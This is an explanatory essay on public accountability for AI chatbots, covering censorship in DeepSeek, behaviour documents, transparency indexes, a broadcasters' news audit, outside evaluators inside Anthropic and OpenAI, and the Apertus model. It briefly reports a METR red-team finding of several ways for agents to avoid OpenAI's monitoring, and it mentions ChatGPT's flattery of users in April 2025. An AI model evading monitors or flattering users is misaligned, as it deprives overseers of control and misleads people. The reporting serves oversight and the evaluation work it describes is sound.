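In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran downloaded DeepSeek models on its own computers and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The center belongs to a rival government, and the White House had asked it to look for such narratives, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. Anyone can download the same model weights and test them with different questions.

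Further training can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China. This is an advantage of open weights over a closed chatbot, although whoever retrains the model also chooses the new answers. A business that downloads the original may never notice the censorship, particularly if it uses the model for customer service and tests it only on prices and delivery times.

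### How the two systems compare

| | US purchasing order | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds agencies; vendors accept the terms by contract | Binding on providers of public services |
| Cost of refusing | The company loses federal sales | The company cannot lawfully offer the service |
| Openness of the criteria | Principles published; test questions can stay secret | Standards published; officials' own questions are not |
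| Appeal | Vendors can take contract disputes to court; the order gives the public no rights | Administrative appeals exist, but courts answer to the party |
| Independence | None, because the president directs the agencies | None, because the CAC is also an office of the Communist Party |

The most important difference (second row) is that an American company can decline to sell to the government and still publish a chatbot that criticises the president, while a Chinese company has no comparable way to offer the public a chatbot that criticises the party. Elections also matter, because a new president could revoke the American order on the first day in office. The American order is therefore not a milder copy of the Chinese system.

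Although the US and Chinese rules differ in legal force, in both countries officials who answer to the political leaders judge whether an AI's answer about those leaders is acceptable. The US rules could be used against either party. A future administration could replace "DEI" in the rules with a right-wing ideology and use the same secret tests and power to suspend a model. Companies that welcomed the first version would have little ground to object.

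### Why a ministry is not an independent overseer

The CAC can demand information from companies, question them and punish them, so it meets Kun's three conditions for accountability. By that test, Chinese AI companies are among the most accountable in the world, but only to the government. Someone who asks a chatbot about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and gets an evasive reply can complain to the company, which is obeying the rules, or to the regulator that enforces them. Public control has not solved the problem of who can contest the answer, because it has moved the decision from a company to a ministry, which is harder to challenge.

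Scholars have much less power. Pan and Xu cannot make DeepSeek change its models' answers. But they publish their questions and methods, so other researchers can repeat the test and a company can dispute it. Scholars can also study the model their own government favours without the government's permission, at least in countries that protect academic freedom.

Courts have power too, but unlike a ministry, they normally act only when someone brings a claim, and they give reasons that a higher court can review. They can also rule against the government. Abbas and colleagues, who call one of their six models of regulation "truth-policing", note that courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that had officials decide what was true. In the Indian case, decided in 2024, a court in Bombay rejected a rule that would have let a government unit label online statements about the government's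 business as false.

The public can complain, switch to another chatbot or vote out officials who misuse their powers. People can do these things sensibly only if they can see the chatbot's instructions and how officials tested it, so secrecy damages public oversight even where elections are free.

Government power is still useful because a public body can force a company to hand over its training records. Scholars often cannot get these records, and an injured person may not know which ones exist. The public body is less likely to abuse this power if ministers cannot dismiss its leaders, if it publishes its criteria, and if companies and affected people can appeal.

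Hickok wants a public register of the AI systems that agencies buy, independent evaluation of vendors' claims, and complaints that reach the government or the public instead of only the vendor. GSA could also publish each model's scores on its own bias tests at little cost. It would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass, but it could release old questions as it replaced them. Researchers could then check whether the questions were fair to both parties and whether Grok had to meet the same standard as its competitors.

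## What companies disclose and what outsiders can check

Governments can force companies to hand over records, but most of what the public knows about commercial AI systems comes from what their developers choose to publish and from tests that outsiders run. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let a few outside evaluators work inside their companies. The published documents describe how a model should behave, and the outside tests show some of what it gets wrong. The evaluators can look for causes, but they have concentrated on dangerous behaviour, not on false or slanted answers.

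### What behaviour documents contain

A behaviour document sets out how a company wants its models to act. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. In August 2026, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) counted these as the only two stand-alone documents of this kind that companies had both published and used in training. Developers can use the text to generate training examples and later to score the model's answers. This training makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

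The Model Spec gives sample requests and examples of good and bad answers under each principle. Claude's constitution, which runs to about 20,000 words according to Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, mostly explains the reasons for the values it describes. An outsider can test a model more easily against the Model Spec, because the examples show what a violation looks like. Reasons may help a model more in situations nobody foresaw, but they leave more room to argue about whether a particular answer was a violation.

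Both companies want their models to be even-handed on disputed political questions. That goal rules out an answer like the one Grok gave under its July 2025 prompt, but it doesn't settle whether an answer about political violence should count incidents or deaths.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. These priorities are more relevant to AI agents than to chatbots that give someone a wrong answer about a mortgage. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027, so testing its current models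 against the draft would not show whether the company keeps its promises.

### Who writes them and who checks the model

Employees write most of the text. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, objects that a few people with unrepresentative views do this behind closed doors for products that billions of people use. OpenAI did survey more than 1,000 people in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec in response, and in 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for an experimental model. In both cases the company decided what to do with the results. Microsoft published a draft first, which at least lets people object before the company trains a model on it.

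OpenAI keeps earlier versions of the Model Spec online and lists the changes. Anthropic replaced its short list of principles from 2023 with a much longer text in January 2026. Comparing versions shows how a company's intentions have changed, but not how its models have. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged flattery when ChatGPT began to flatter people in April 2025.

Both companies admit that their models do not always follow the text. Anthropic says it reports departures in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model. Frazier points out that no third party enforces either document, although outsiders can test models against them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. Software wrote requests to test each statement, and AI models, including the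 developers' own, judged the replies. Compliance differed by as much as 20 percent between developers. The method is cheap enough to repeat after every update, but an AI judge may miss the same faults its developer missed in training.

### Proposals for public involvement

Frazier belongs to a working group of 13 scholars and practitioners that wants to bring behaviour documents under some form of democratic control. Its research agenda has four strands:

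- which values models should have, and what should happen when those values conflict
- who should choose the values, and what would give them authority over a private company
- how developers train values into models and measure whether the models follow them
- how to detect departures from the values and respond to them

The group left the list of questions under each strand blank and invited others to fill it in, so the agenda offers few answers. The question of authority looks the hardest. A company can ignore a citizens' panel unless a law or contract requires otherwise, and a law giving the panel power over a chatbot's political answers would raise some of the same problems as the American purchasing order.

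The agenda also gives weight to the objection that many disputes have no correct set of values. On that view, developers should build models that represent a range of reasonable positions, and the public should decide only the limits of that range. This would work well for the question about political violence, where a good answer can report both counts. It would work badly for the question of whether Verlagshaus24 runs a subscription scam, because the publisher is entitled to a correct answer rather than a range of opinions.

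Two proposals are more specific. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Frazier suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its precise design open. According to Willrich (2026), in *The Week That Was*, Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed want AI companies to set up court-like bodies whose decisions would guide models in difficult cases. The bodies' rulings would build up as precedents that the public could read and developers could use in training. Such a body could give people like Charlie Savage a reasoned decision on a complaint, provided they could bring cases and the company could not dismiss the judges.

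McMullan and Frazier argue that the US government could probably require a company to publish its behaviour document, because courts allow compulsory disclosure of uncontroversial facts. Forcing the company to add a line against "wokeness" would probably be unconstitutional, because the document expresses its authors' values. Courts have not settled the point, but the distinction would help accountability by letting the public see a company's instructions while preventing officials from writing them.

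### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers can disclose more than behaviour documents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores.

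The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place at 14. OpenAI scored 35.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. The last two scores are not directly comparable, because the 2025 test was harder and covered a different group of companies. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. Some of the decline was real, since AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. The 2025 index also reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent.

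Companies were most secretive about training data. On average they earned 15 percent of the points for describing its size, languages and subjects and for giving outsiders access to it. They earned 67 percent on policies for model behaviour. Outsiders therefore know more about what a company wants its model to say than about the text the model learned from, through which Chinese state media and other interested parties can influence the model.

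A company earns a point in the Index for disclosing something, even if the disclosure is not enough to hold it to account. All 13 companies received the point for a change log, yet Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders often cannot confirm which model is on offer. xAI earned three of the four points for behaviour policy while it was still publishing Grok's prompts, but it stopped updating them in November 2025, a month before the Index appeared. The Index also does not measure accuracy, so a company could score 100 even if its chatbot was usually wrong.

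Other reviews have found similar gaps. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named the person or team accountable for responsible AI. Someone in the Aachen doctor's position would not know whom to write to if the ordinary complaint form failed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) adds that developers increasingly share information privately, while public disclosure about the effects of their models remains uneven. Information shared privately may help a regulator, but it doesn't help a person deciding whether to sue.

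### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

Outsiders can check a chatbot's answers without help from its developer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest such checks. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

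The broadcasters chose 30 questions that people had asked, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake and whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025 they put these to the free version of each assistant. Journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. An inaccuracy that could materially mislead the reader, for example, counted as a significant issue.

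By this standard, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, though not necessarily a false claim. The most common issues were sourcing problems, such as giving no source or citing one that did not support the claim, which appeared in 31 percent of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20 percent, and 14 percent lacked important context.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
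|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. The other three averaged about 34 percent. In one case, Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as news. Its link led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information.

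Results also varied widely by subject. 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mixed fact with opinion. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which included extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters.

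Some features of the test make the figures hard to apply to ordinary use. Each request told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people would not ask for this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing errors. But many broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites stopped doing so for the test, which should have helped the assistants. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with chatbots for readers and want regulators to make their work more prominent. Hiding the assistants' names kept reviewers from favouring one assistant over another but could not remove a general dislike of AI answers. The test also had no comparison group of human-written news summaries judged in the same way.

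The assistants had improved since a smaller BBC study published in February 2025. The share of the BBC's answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in that study to 37 percent in the later one. All four assistants have changed a great deal since, so the 2025 percentages should not be used to describe current products. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still citing them in July 2026. At that time, 10 percent of people in a large survey used chatbots for news.

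Smaller audits in 2026 suggest that some of the problems remain. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims about wars, the royal family and AI-generated images before and after it published articles correcting them. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reviews other tests in which chatbots got the facts right but lent credibility to conspiracy theories through poor judgement and missing context, which a score for factual accuracy would miss.

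### What an outside test cannot find

The broadcasters could measure Gemini's sourcing errors but could not find their cause. Gemini may have retrieved the wrong pages, attached the right links to the wrong sentences, or made up claims and then looked for sources. Each fault needs a different fix, and only Google had the records to tell them apart. By contrast, outsiders who had Grok's system prompt could trace a slant on abortion to one guideline.

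Outside tests also go out of date quickly. The broadcasters published their results in October 2025, more than four months after collecting the answers, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT. If a developer changes a model halfway through a test, the researchers may not notice.

Outsiders also cannot see what happens in private conversations. The journalists started a new chat for each question, whereas the Raines' lawsuit concerns a teenager who talked to ChatGPT for months while it stored intimate details. Researchers can simulate long conversations, but they cannot tell how often dangerous ones occur among hundreds of millions of users. Only the developer has that information, and every developer in the Transparency Index declined to give detailed usage figures for its main model.

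### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
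| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over what they publish | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

These terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights than METR. Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal powers, these evaluators depend on the company's agreement.

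Outsiders can find more when a company gives them access. Before OpenAI announced the new agreements, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began, which an outsider with only a ChatGPT account could not have discovered. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

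Redactions limit how much the public can check. In November METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, based partly on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. METR still criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

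Evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

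METR's reports concern AI agents that escape control and AI that speeds up its own development. They do not examine whether Claude's answers about the news are accurate or whether ChatGPT's answers about political violence favour one side. Focusing on dangerous behaviour is reasonable for a small staff, since an uncontrolled agent could do far more damage than a badly sourced summary. But a company can have six evaluators in its offices and still have no independent check on changes to what millions of people read about an election.

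Evaluators could use the same kind of access to examine content. An evaluator who could see OpenAI's training changes in April 2025 might have removed the signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings and measured whether the flattery went away. An evaluator inside Google could trace one of Gemini's bad links back through the retrieval system. Neither task would require access to the most sensitive research. The evaluators would need a right to publish their findings on content, including findings that embarrass the company but reveal no secrets.

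### Apertus, a publicly built model

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, from more than 1,000 languages. The Transparency Index covers only companies, so it does not score Apertus.

The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), comes with the weights, the training code, the tests and the programs that prepared the data. The developers also released versions saved during training. They used only openly available text and removed material from websites that had since opted out of AI training. A researcher can use these releases to search the training data for a false claim, or to compare saved versions and find out when the model began to repeat it. Among the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM released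 code that lets others train and run its model.

Openness helps people find the cause of an answer, but it does not determine who must correct it. When Apertus was released, its terms of use required users to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims, much as some AI coding companies require their customers to do. If a bank built its chatbot on Apertus, the brother with the mortgage would probably still have to pursue the bank, and the bank could not expect compensation from the developer.

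Correcting a released model is also difficult, because its developer cannot change every downloaded copy at once, the way Google can with AI Overviews. The universities that released Apertus said they would publish a file of requests to delete personal data, which anyone running the model could use to filter its output. They advised downloading the file every six months, but a deployer who ignores the advice can go on publishing data that people have asked to have deleted.

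Public ownership also does not settle whose values the model should have. Researchers, not voters, wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide its answers on controversial subjects, drawing on traditions such as neutrality and consensus. Users in other countries have no more say over the charter than over the Model Spec. A government that pays for a model may also be tempted to influence its answers. Full publication makes such influence harder to hide because outsiders could compare versions, but a business can still add a secret system prompt to its own copy.

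### The costs of wider access

Companies have reasons to withhold information. A competitor could copy an expensive training method, and Wan and colleagues note that companies facing copyright suits have an incentive to say little about their data. Liability can also discourage transparency, because a company that tests for a danger and publishes the result creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which can help people who sue. Courts could reduce this problem by treating honest testing and prompt repair as evidence of care, and by drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company chose not to test for an obvious danger.

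IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do the same. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which often want to know what they are buying, and it estimated that it spent $10 million on the model scored in the Index. The leading developers spend far more on each model, and disclosure would give their rivals more to copy. Even so, protecting trade secrets hardly justifies hiding the date of an update or the results of a test for political slant.

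Privacy is a stronger reason to restrict access to conversations, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and affairs. Auditors can avoid most of the problem by writing their own questions, as the broadcasters did. For research on real use, developers can release totals or let approved researchers analyze chats on the company's computers without copying them. Anthropic has published aggregated findings from a million conversations. But when the company decides what to count, outsiders may never learn about a problem it did not think to look for.

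Publishing some information would also help attackers. Frazier accepts that very detailed accounts of how developers train a model's behaviour could show people how to undo it. This argument has limits, because eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think such descriptions weaken security little, if at all.

Developers can also train a model to pass a known test. If the broadcasters used the same 30 questions every year, a company could perfect those answers without improving any others. For news, auditors can prevent this fairly easily by writing new questions each week about events that happened after the model's training ended. They would need to repeat the test often and publish the results within days, which would be expensive with 271 journalists reading answers by hand. Software could check whether each link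 supports the claim beside it, leaving the journalists more time for the answers where context and judgement matter most.
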